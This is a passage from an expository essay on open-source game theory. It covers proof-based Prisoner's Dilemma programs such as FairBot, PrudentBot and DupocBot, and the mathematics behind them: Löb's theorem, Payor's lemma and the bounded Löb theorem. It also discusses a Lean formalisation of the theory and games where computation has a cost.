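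Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, applies the theorem to whole universes. The first assumption is that a computer could calculate everything measurable about a universe's future. The second is that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with memory that its users can extend whenever they need more. A universe that meets the second assumption can simulate any universe that meets the first, so two universes that meet both can simulate each other. Wolpert uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe that meets both can also simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation.

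The comparison with boxes fails because the computer holds a finite program rather than a finished copy of the universe. It works out the copy's history step by step, using more memory as it goes. The objection does apply to machines with fixed memory, which can't store every possible state of an equal machine and still have room for their own bookkeeping.

Kleene's theorem doesn't guarantee that the simulation is fast. Wolpert notes that people watching a simulation of their own universe would find it running more slowly than the universe itself, so they would see a delayed version of themselves. This kind of delay can make trade impossible. If A and B each run the other to the end before deciding, each would have to take longer than the other, so neither would finish, as with Mirror.

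The theorem removes the contradiction from mutual simulation but doesn't guarantee that the simulation produces an answer. An answer requires some run to stop without waiting for another, as the grounded program does with probability ε. A doesn't have to run faster than the real B. B's program makes fresh random choices each time it runs, so A's simulation samples how that program tends to behave, and A can stop at a depth determined by its own random choices. A could also avoid the wait by proving what B's program will do without running it.

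## How can two agents prove that they will both cooperate?

CliqueBot also avoids running its opponent, but it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues liken a population of CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and CliqueBot still couldn't assess a program that wasn't listed.

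Programmers match text anyway, because it is easy. Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold in which many entries cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan adds that this doesn't quite make sense on reflection, presumably because a program can contain the string and still defect.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It looks for this proof in Peano Arithmetic, or PA for short. The definition of FairBot mentions FairBot, but Howard's method for writing out one's own text takes care of that. In the idealised version, the search covers every finite proof, however long, and FairBot defects if none of them will do. (A version that gives up at a fixed length behaves the same way in the matches below if the limit is high enough.)

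If everything PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects. But it is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting the length-limited version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted that the search would find no proof within the limit and the program would defect. Most of them thought a proof about B would need a proof about A inside it, and so on without end.

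Another reason to expect defection is that it looks consistent. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes how the players could be stuck in a "circle of suspicion", where each defects because the other might.

In fact they both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb had published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

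Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if p is provable, then p", then PA proves p. So PA can prove "if p is provable, then p" only for statements that it can also prove outright, even though asserting this for every p only amounts to saying that PA's proofs are reliable.

For example, let p be 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

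The proof is easier to follow in symbols. □p means "p has a proof in PA", p → q means "if p, then q", and p ↔ q means "p exactly when q". We need three facts about provability:

- **Checking.** If PA proves p, then PA also proves □p, because checking a finished proof is a finite calculation.
- **Joining.** PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q), because a proof of p → q followed by a proof of p gives a proof of q.
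- **Checking the check.** PA proves □p → □□p, because the argument for the first fact can itself be carried out in arithmetic.

Now suppose that PA proves □C → C for some statement C. PA then proves each of these lines:

1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence Ψ (psi) that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then C".
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → C), from line 1 by checking and joining.
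3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □C), from line 2 by joining.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by checking the check.
5. □Ψ → □C, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □Ψ → C, from line 5 and the assumption that □C → C.
7. Ψ, from lines 1 and 6, because line 6 is what Ψ amounts to.
8. □Ψ, from line 7 by checking.
9. C, from lines 6 and 8.

This comes close to a paradox. If Ψ were "if this sentence is *true*, then C", a similar argument would prove any C, even a false one. With "has a proof" instead of "is true", the argument fails at line 6 unless PA already proves □C → C. PA doesn't prove this for most statements, but a programmer can write a program that makes □C → C true of the program's own behaviour.

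### Two FairBots written differently

Suppose A and B each submit a FairBot, written in different programming languages. Let A also stand for the statement that A's program cooperates with B's, and let B stand for the statement that B's program cooperates with A's. By definition, B's program cooperates if it finds a proof that A's does, and the other way round:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' definitions.
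2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds such a proof, and so each of them does cooperate.

Self-reference makes this kind of agreement possible here, although sceptics blame it for making such agreement impossible. The proof uses only one fact about each program, which is that it will cooperate if a proof of the other's cooperation exists. From that fact, the proof uses the sentence Ψ to reach its conclusion in a finite number of steps. It never follows one search inside another, as the audiences expected it would.

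Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can get the 3 points for defecting alone. The most an opponent can get is 2, which is what another FairBot gets.

Two agents who each cooperate exactly when they expect the other to cooperate have two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If "expect" means "have a proof", only mutual cooperation is left. If both FairBots defected, PA would contain no proof that they cooperate, but we have just found one. Barasz and colleagues explain that the symmetry breaks because each program needs positive proof before it will cooperate.

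We can check this explanation by reversing what the program looks for. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems the nicer of the two programs because it never defects against a cooperator. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there is a proof that both defect, both will, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The programs therefore make the move they search for a proof of, rather than their default move.

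Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions could use an argument like this. Each would first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and let the other's representatives inspect its rules and staff. Both would then sign a document stating that it is a self-fulfilling prediction of their cooperation. With those policies in place, the document would be enough to make both institutions cooperate, even though nothing in it would be enforceable as a contract. Institutions that resemble CUPOD could instead start defecting once they understood each other well enough.

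### PrudentBot, and what incompleteness costs

Like the grounded program, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so misses a point it could have won by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake and illustrate it with the common cold. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, with a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is cooperating, but nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect people in return.

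Their alternative is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and the first test makes it unexploitable.

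The second test needs a stronger system than PA because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that FairBot's search fails must also establish that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

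Incompleteness is therefore an obstacle here, although it wasn't for two FairBots. PA can prove that a program *finds* something by exhibiting what it finds, but if a program does something by default because a search fails, PA can't prove that it will.

FairBot against the idealised CUPOD is another example. CUPOD cooperates only if it finds no proof that FairBot defects, so FairBot can't prove that CUPOD will cooperate, and defects. CUPOD can't prove that FairBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. Critch and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the same happens when both programs have a limit on proof length.

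Even with the added axiom, the same problem returns when the opponent uses a stronger proof system. Suppose PrudentBot meets a FairBot that looks for its proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. To show that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that PA+1 is consistent, which it can't do in PA+1. The opponent therefore fails the second test, and both programs defect. They get 1 each, although both are unexploitable and willing to cooperate, and differ only in how much they assume about arithmetic. This case comes from a reader's comment on *Is there only one FairBot* (2026). PrudentBot could use a still stronger system for the second test, and Barasz and colleagues note that this would let it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. However strong the system, there will still be some partners it can't cooperate with.

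PrudentBot never plays DefectBot, but the second test has a purpose. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind needs to check how its opponent treats some third party. Suppose a program checks only how opponents treat the program itself, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

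### Working out who cooperates with whom

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they behave identically.

A program can work out what any two modal agents will do, even though no program can decide in general what is provable in arithmetic, because the agents' definitions use only a small part of arithmetic. They can combine statements about moves with "and", "or", "not" and □, but they can't refer to an unsolved conjecture or to whether some unrelated program stops. Logicians call the logic of such statements Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, a computer can decide whether any formula is provable in GL, though very long formulas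 could take an impractical amount of time. Barasz and a co-author, Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that works out what two modal agents do against each other, and the team used it to check the examples in their paper.

We can work out the programs' moves by hand, one level at a time. At level 0, we count every statement as provable. At each higher level, we count a statement as provable in PA if it holds at all lower levels. Level 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA can't exclude. PA+1 does exclude it, so we ignore level 0 for proofs in PA+1. Assuming PA is sound, each program really makes the move it eventually settles on as the levels increase.

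| Program | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot using PA+1 | DefectBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | FairBot using PA+1 | C | C | D | D |
| FairBot using PA+1 | PrudentBot | C | C | C | D |

In the second row, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because every statement counts as provable there, including "DefectBot cooperates". That statement no longer counts as provable at level 1, because DefectBot defected at level 0, so FairBot defects from then on. To pass PrudentBot's second test, an opponent must have a D against DefectBot at every level the test doesn't ignore. The test uses PA+1, which ignores level 0. The ordinary FairBot passes because its only C is at level 0, but the FairBot that uses PA+1 fails because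 it also has a C at level 1.

Each level depends only on the levels below it, so there is always exactly one way to fill in the table. This is why modal agents avoid the trouble that Contrarian caused. The rule "cooperate exactly when the opponent defects" has no solution when a program that follows it meets its copy. A modal agent can't follow that rule, because its own rule may refer to the opponent's move only inside a □. The nearest it can get is "cooperate exactly when there is no proof that the opponent cooperates". Two copies of this agent cooperate because PA cannot prove that they do, which puts them in the same position as Gödel's unprovable sentence.

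### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Andrew Critch presented a shorter way to prove cooperation. It uses James Payor's lemma that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The follow-up, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, puts this in everyday terms. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group *trustworthy* if □x → x holds, meaning that it will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. The lemma's premise is then that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

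1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. (This is true by logic alone.)
2. □x → □(□x → x). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. (From line 1, by checking and joining.)
3. □(□x → x) → x. If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. (This is the premise.)
4. □x → x. The group is trustworthy. (From lines 2 and 3.)
5. □(□x → x). The group is provably trustworthy. (From line 4, by checking.)
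6. x. The group cooperates. (From lines 3 and 5.)

To apply this to three agents, let □x mean that all three have a proof of x, each in its own formal system. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, so if all three can prove it, all three cooperate. This conditional is the lemma's premise, and the lemma then implies that all three do cooperate. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about eighteen for one that has to establish Löb's theorem first.

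Payor's proof needs neither the specially constructed sentence Ψ nor the fact that □p → □□p, both of which Löb's proof used. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that Payor's lemma, unlike Löb's theorem, therefore holds in every "normal" modal logic (any logic whose □ obeys the checking and joining rules). This is why some researchers hope to extend the lemma to agents who are only fairly sure of each other. The only remaining self-reference is in the agents' programs, which refer to what the whole group will do.

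In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Abram Demski calls □x "belief" in x and □(□x → x) "trust" in x. By Löb's theorem, if you have trust in x, you have belief in x. By Payor's lemma, if you can prove that trust in x implies x, you have belief in x. When □ means provability, trust and belief are equivalent, so the premises of the two results are too, but proving this requires Löb's theorem.

### Do Payor's agents cooperate for sensible reasons?

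For two players, the corresponding agent cooperates exactly when it can prove □A → B, which means "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Suppose A follows this rule and B is a FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that A does. Then □A → B is true by B's definition, so A can prove it immediately and cooperates. B can follow the same reasoning to prove that A cooperates, so it cooperates too. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor calls a construction much like this one the cleanest he knows for two agents.

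Some readers of Critch's post noticed that A would cooperate even with DefectBot if it could prove that there is *no* proof of its own cooperation. An "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, as in Bonanno's example of the $100, so □A → B would then be true whatever B did. One reader thought such cooperation selfless and self-destructive, and asked why any agent would choose to be like that.

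Payor replied that A can never find such a proof. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that A cooperates, so proving that no proof of A's cooperation exists would also prove that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needed a stronger system because of this same limit, but here the limit helps A. Payor wasn't entirely happy with this and wrote that perhaps "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out". When proofs are limited in length, an agent can sometimes prove that no proof up to a given length exists, so the length limits need to be chosen carefully.

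Other comments on the post give a more direct answer. A cooperates only after finding a proof of □A → B. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that A cooperates, and hence proves □A. From □A → B and □A, PA proves B. So A cooperates only when there is a proof that B does. Conversely, if there is a proof of B, there is also a proof of □A → B, so A cooperates. Payor's agent therefore behaves the same as FairBot, which removes the worry about self-destructiveness, at least when proofs can be of any length.

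This was not clear at first. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, from March 2026, still treats the two as different kinds of FairBot and prefers Payor's because it is easier to reason about. The post uses possible worlds, which work much like the levels in the table. Assuming that one agent defects leads to a contradiction in two steps ("I imagine you imagining me, and we're done"). The author needed four steps to make the corresponding argument for the original FairBot. A follow-up in July states in its title that the new FairBot is just the original one, and *Is there only one FairBot* makes the same point.

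Even so, the reformulation makes the reasoning much easier to imagine from a player's point of view. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* defines *betrayal* as defecting against someone who provably cooperates with you. A fair player defects only if it can't rule out that its opponent will betray it. Fair players therefore never betray anyone. If I am fair and there is a proof that you will cooperate with me, then you won't betray me, so I cooperate. If we are both fair and know it, I know that you don't betray anyone, so I cooperate, and you do the same. According to the post, Löb's theorem is still necessary to show that the old and new definitions of fairness agree.

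Payor's deeper complaint is about how the agents decide. He wants an agent to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it, correctly understanding how its action affects its opponent. The implication □A → B doesn't express that dependence, since it also holds for an opponent that cooperates no matter what. Payor had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem, but conceded that "the core mechanism really does echo" it.

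I think the complaint is fair, and trying to build a prudent version shows the difficulty. The March post proposed a PrudentBot that checks what its opponent would do if there were a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and what the opponent would do if there were a proof that PrudentBot defects. This is much closer to how a person would think, and it doesn't mention DefectBot. But the design seemed to have a fatal flaw. To get the right answer about a FairBot in the second case, the program has to assume that PA is consistent inside the imagined situation as well as outside it.

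### What the proofs take for granted

So far we have assumed that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. FairBot needs soundness, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Suppose A's FairBot used PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, this system is consistent if PA is. Now suppose B submits a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. A's system proves that B will cooperate, so A cooperates, but B defects. A gets 0 and B gets 3. A can't use its own system to prove that the system is sound, so it has to rely on it without proof. For ordinary arithmetic, I find soundness the least worrying of the assumptions.

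The partners also need to share some principles, but surprisingly few. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can use different formal systems, as long as both can prove everything in some shared core that is strong enough for the argument above. The two systems may even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) will cooperate with one that uses PA+1, although the first system has an axiom saying that PA is inconsistent and the second has one saying that PA is consistent. PA can serve as the core, and any civilisation that builds computers will presumably have discovered something equivalent to it.

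Demski is less optimistic and describes cooperation based on Löb's theorem as very fragile. If an agent is confident that two systems are sound, it shouldn't matter much whether it reasons in one or in a slightly stronger one, but the difference "can make or break cooperation". The two views are compatible because they concern different tasks. FairBots only have to prove that something happens, and the shared core is enough for that. The difference between systems matters when an agent must also prove that something *doesn't* happen, as PrudentBot does, or as Demski's more general agents do when they compare the consequences of several actions. An agent that wants to avoid cooperating needlessly with CooperateBots therefore has to consider how strong its partner's system is, while FairBot avoids this problem because it cooperates with them anyway.

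The most demanding assumption is that each side can read the other's program. A doesn't need to understand all of B's code, but it must prove □A → B, meaning that B will cooperate if there is a proof that A will. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will too. It won't cooperate with an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would cooperate. So agents in a population with many FairBots benefit from having readable code. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because they assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

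In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch nevertheless applies these arguments to agents with no causal contact. He argues that they would do better to write out arguments about each other than to simulate each other, because nested arguments avoid the endless recursion of nested simulations. The proofs above support his point about recursion. But each FairBot started from a proved fact about the other's program, and the forest-lovers and diamond-lovers have no program to read. They would have to derive □A → B from general knowledge about civilisations, which seldom amounts to a proof.

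## Do the proofs still work with limited computing power?

Nobody could run the idealised FairBot. If its opponent defects, no proof of cooperation exists, so FairBot would search through finite proofs for ever and never reach the step where it defects. A usable version checks only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and it is also known as DupocBot. Only finitely many texts are that short, and a computer can check each one mechanically, so the search always stops and the halting problem is no obstacle for two DupocBots.

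The size of the budget matters even in very simple matches. CupodBot, the version of CUPOD with a budget, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a budget of ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because any proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), it finds a proof and defects.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

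The argument for two idealised FairBots only needed a proof to exist, however long it was. DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols, and that proof has to be about another search through proofs of up to k symbols, so it might always be slightly too long. We also can't settle the question by starting with small values of k and working up, because DupocBot's move depends on what it can prove about an opponent with the same k, not on what programs with smaller k do.

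In 2019 Andrew Critch proved that the proof does fit once k is large enough. The result is called the parametric bounded Löb theorem. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "two DupocBots with budget k cooperate", and let f(k) be a budget that grows with k. Suppose the proof system can prove the following for every k above some starting point:

*If p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k] is true.*

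Then there is a threshold such that the system proves p[k] for every k above it.

The theorem also requires f(k) to stay above some constant multiple of the logarithm of k once k is large. A single proof covers all large values of k, but applying it to a particular k requires a few more lines that mention k, and writing k takes about log k symbols. A million takes only 20 binary digits, so a budget of a million symbols leaves plenty of room. A budget that stayed fixed while k grew would eventually be too small even to write k.

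For two DupocBots, f(k) is k. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that they cooperate, each bot finds it and cooperates, and the system can prove this implication from their code. The theorem then implies that they cooperate for every large enough k. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect.

Some programs, such as CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), need the slack that f(k) allows. CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. A proof that both cooperate can be turned into a proof of this "if" statement by adding a few lines. If the first proof takes at most k/2 symbols, the extra lines fit in the remaining k/2, so we can set f(k) to k/2 and apply the theorem. Two CIMCICs therefore cooperate, and so do a CIMCIC and a DupocBot. More generally, DupocBot cooperates with any opponent that, roughly speaking, always rewards cooperation that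 is easy to verify.

The programs can cooperate without proof that the other is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent if their random choices are independent.

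The main weakness of these results is that nobody has worked out how large k must be.

### A proof system written out in full

Critch and colleagues listed properties that a suitable proof system should have, but didn't choose a particular one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines one exactly. This system, S, is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A single extra axiom makes one symbol equal to 0 and the other to 1, but leaves open which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

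They then wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a sceptical reader needs to check only ten definitions and trust the logic library beneath them.

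About 96,000 of those lines prove something that Critch and colleagues had assumed. The argument for Löb's theorem relies on the system being able to verify its own proofs, and with a budget, the verification must not be too long. Critch and colleagues assumed that its length was at most a fixed multiple of the original proof's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit for S, in which the verification's length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the original's. This is enough when k is very large, because the proofs to be verified have a length of about a power of log k, which is then tiny compared with k. But k may have to be enormous, since the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k only once k passes 10³². The verification could be far shorter than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation at any budget a real computer could search.

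Formalising the theory also exposed a mistake. A program called DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. In fact, DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough. If DIMCID defects, the statement is true because its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore quickly yield a proof of the statement, which would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it does defect, whatever its opponent does.

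### DupocBot against CupodBot

The idealised FairBot defects against the idealised CUPOD, which cooperates, because PA can't prove that an endless search fails. This explanation doesn't apply to programs with budgets, because S can prove that a search of k symbols fails by checking all the texts one by one. What matters then is how long such a proof must be, so the conjecture that the outcome stays the same was still open.

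Critch and colleagues pointed out that symmetry alone doesn't settle how CupodBot and DupocBot act against each other. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. If the proof system also treated the actions symmetrically, the programs would make opposite moves, and DupocBot would be the one to defect, because it never cooperates with a defector. But the actions are not swapped in the proof system. If it codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement about one action might have a slightly shorter proof than the matching statement about the other. One program's proof search could then succeed while the other's fails, and both programs would make the same move.

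Duclaux and colleagues designed S to remove this flaw. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any proof in S and swap the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of arithmetic don't contain these symbols, the extra axiom appears in S in both orders, and the rules of logic treat all such symbols alike. The result is therefore a proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length.
2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Each of these statements is the swapped version of the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
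3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false, and S proves only true statements.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 2 needs care because S refers to programs by number, and swapping the action symbols doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by giving each program a name that contains the action symbols, so the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

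The result holds at every computing budget, however small. In the game of forests and diamonds, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets nothing. But the proof requires S to treat the two actions exactly symmetrically, so it doesn't settle the question for systems that don't.

### When a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues analysed all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with itself. They worked out the results of 69 pairings for large budgets. The other nine results depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed.

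A program called AntiBot illustrates the difficulty. It searches a sound proof system, S, for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true, but has no proof in S of at most k symbols.

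This is a version of Gödel's unprovable sentence with a limit on proof length. Gödel's sentence has no proof of any length, whereas S can prove the sentence about AntiBot by checking every text of up to k symbols, but that proof must be longer than k symbols. So when a search with budget k fails, another program with the same budget may be unable to find a proof that it failed.

This matters when one program cooperates by default and the other cooperates only if it finds a proof that the first will. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is, letter for letter, CupodBot with budget k. If it finds one it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. Against DupocBot that statement is false, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. A person comparing DupocBot's text with CupodBot's could quickly see that they differ. But to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot has to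 prove that the search fails, and its proof must fit within the same limit of k symbols.

Nobody knows whether a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates is short enough, because it must also show that S has no contradiction shorter than about k symbols. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DupocBot is CupodBot. If S contained a short contradiction, CupodTrollBot could therefore extend it by a few lines into a proof of this falsehood, and would then defect.

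For any given n, S can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because this is a finite check. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, which only prevents S from proving it for all n at once. But we don't know how long the proof must be. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, whom Duclaux and colleagues cite, showed that its length must be at least n raised to some fixed positive power. If that power were one half, the proof for n = 1,000,000 would need at least 1,000 symbols. Whether about n symbols are enough is an open question, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. If DupocBot could find its proof about CupodTrollBot at every large budget, the answer would be yes.

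PrudentBot has the same difficulty with its second test, since DupocBot defects against DefectBot only because its search fails. The idealised PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system there, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program with a budget has no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. They give both of PrudentBot's tests the same budget k, and the results depend on whether the proof of failure fits:

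| Match | The proof doesn't fit | The proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against CupodTrollBot | DupocBot defects, CupodTrollBot cooperates | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot against DupocBot | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | Both defect | Both cooperate |

DupocBot could avoid the problem with CupodTrollBot if its own budget were much larger than the troll's, because the failure of the troll's finite search can be proved in a finite number of steps. Two partners can't both have the larger budget, though, just as two programs can't both run each other to the end. Making cooperation depend on finding a proof, as DupocBot does, is safer than making it the default.

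### Is it cheaper to prove or to simulate?

A search that is certain to stop may still take too long to be useful. The simplest method is to check every possible text, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a proof. With 100 available characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of fifty characters, and each extra character multiplies the number by 100. Oesterheld saw this as a serious objection to proof-based programs. The ε-grounded program, by comparison, needs ten runs on average when ε is 0.1.

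Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds regardless of the search order. If the proof that two DupocBots cooperate comes first on both programs' lists, both will find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. They argue that proof can even be more efficient than simulation if the programs first try statements that would close a loop of mutual reasoning. They conjecture that two DupocBots using existing software for guided proof search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how different the two programs could be before this stops working.

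The Lean formalisation doesn't test this conjecture. It proves what the programs would do but doesn't run them, because Duclaux and colleagues consider the full searches impractical. For many pairings, it also shows only that a short enough proof exists, without writing out a proof that could go at the top of a list.

Reordering the list also helps only when there is a proof to find. DupocBot would still have to check every remaining text before defecting against DefectBot. It could save time by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects, and stopping if it found one. This wouldn't change its move, because a sound system can't prove both that the opponent cooperates and that it defects. But DupocBot would still need the full search against an opponent whose move has no short proof either way.

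Many realistic opponents may be easier to simulate than to prove things about. Cooper and colleagues call simulation more practical than proof, partly because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. A simulator can run the network without understanding it. Proof has the advantage when the opponent is slow but simple. If a program counts to a trillion and then cooperates, a simulator has to wait for it to finish counting, but a short proof can establish that it will cooperate.

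The two approaches are at least compatible, but PrudentBot's second test has to be loosened for the ε-grounded program, which occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. Oesterheld describes a version that requires only a proof that the opponent is highly likely to defect against DefectBot.

### When computation has a price

If computation reduces a player's payoff, players have to consider whether a proof is worth finding. Duclaux and colleagues first studied the case where it doesn't. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, and in 955 of them it shared the population with both CooperateBot and a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with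 CooperateBot. The outcomes of two pairings depend on whether a proof of failure fits within the computing limit. The main results assume that it doesn't, but if it does, 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation.

CooperateBot does no searching, but it earned only as much as DupocBot in these final populations because searching didn't reduce DupocBot's payoff. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies games in which players choose programs and their payoffs can fall with the program's running time, memory use or complexity. In its opening example, you see a large odd number and must decide whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. In ordinary game theory, the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. If computation reduces your payoff, giving up is better for long enough numbers.

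Such games may have no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Suppose players lose 2 points for running a program that makes random choices and 1 point for running one that doesn't. A player who randomises can always do better by switching to a single move that does best against the opponent's strategy, because this saves a point and loses nothing. So neither player randomises in an equilibrium. But if neither randomises, at least one of them isn't winning and could win by switching to another move.

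The same problem can arise even if the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it can never produce exactly one third. It can come extremely close, so the players still have strategies where neither could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass also show that an equilibrium exists under certain natural conditions, one of which is that randomising carries no penalty.

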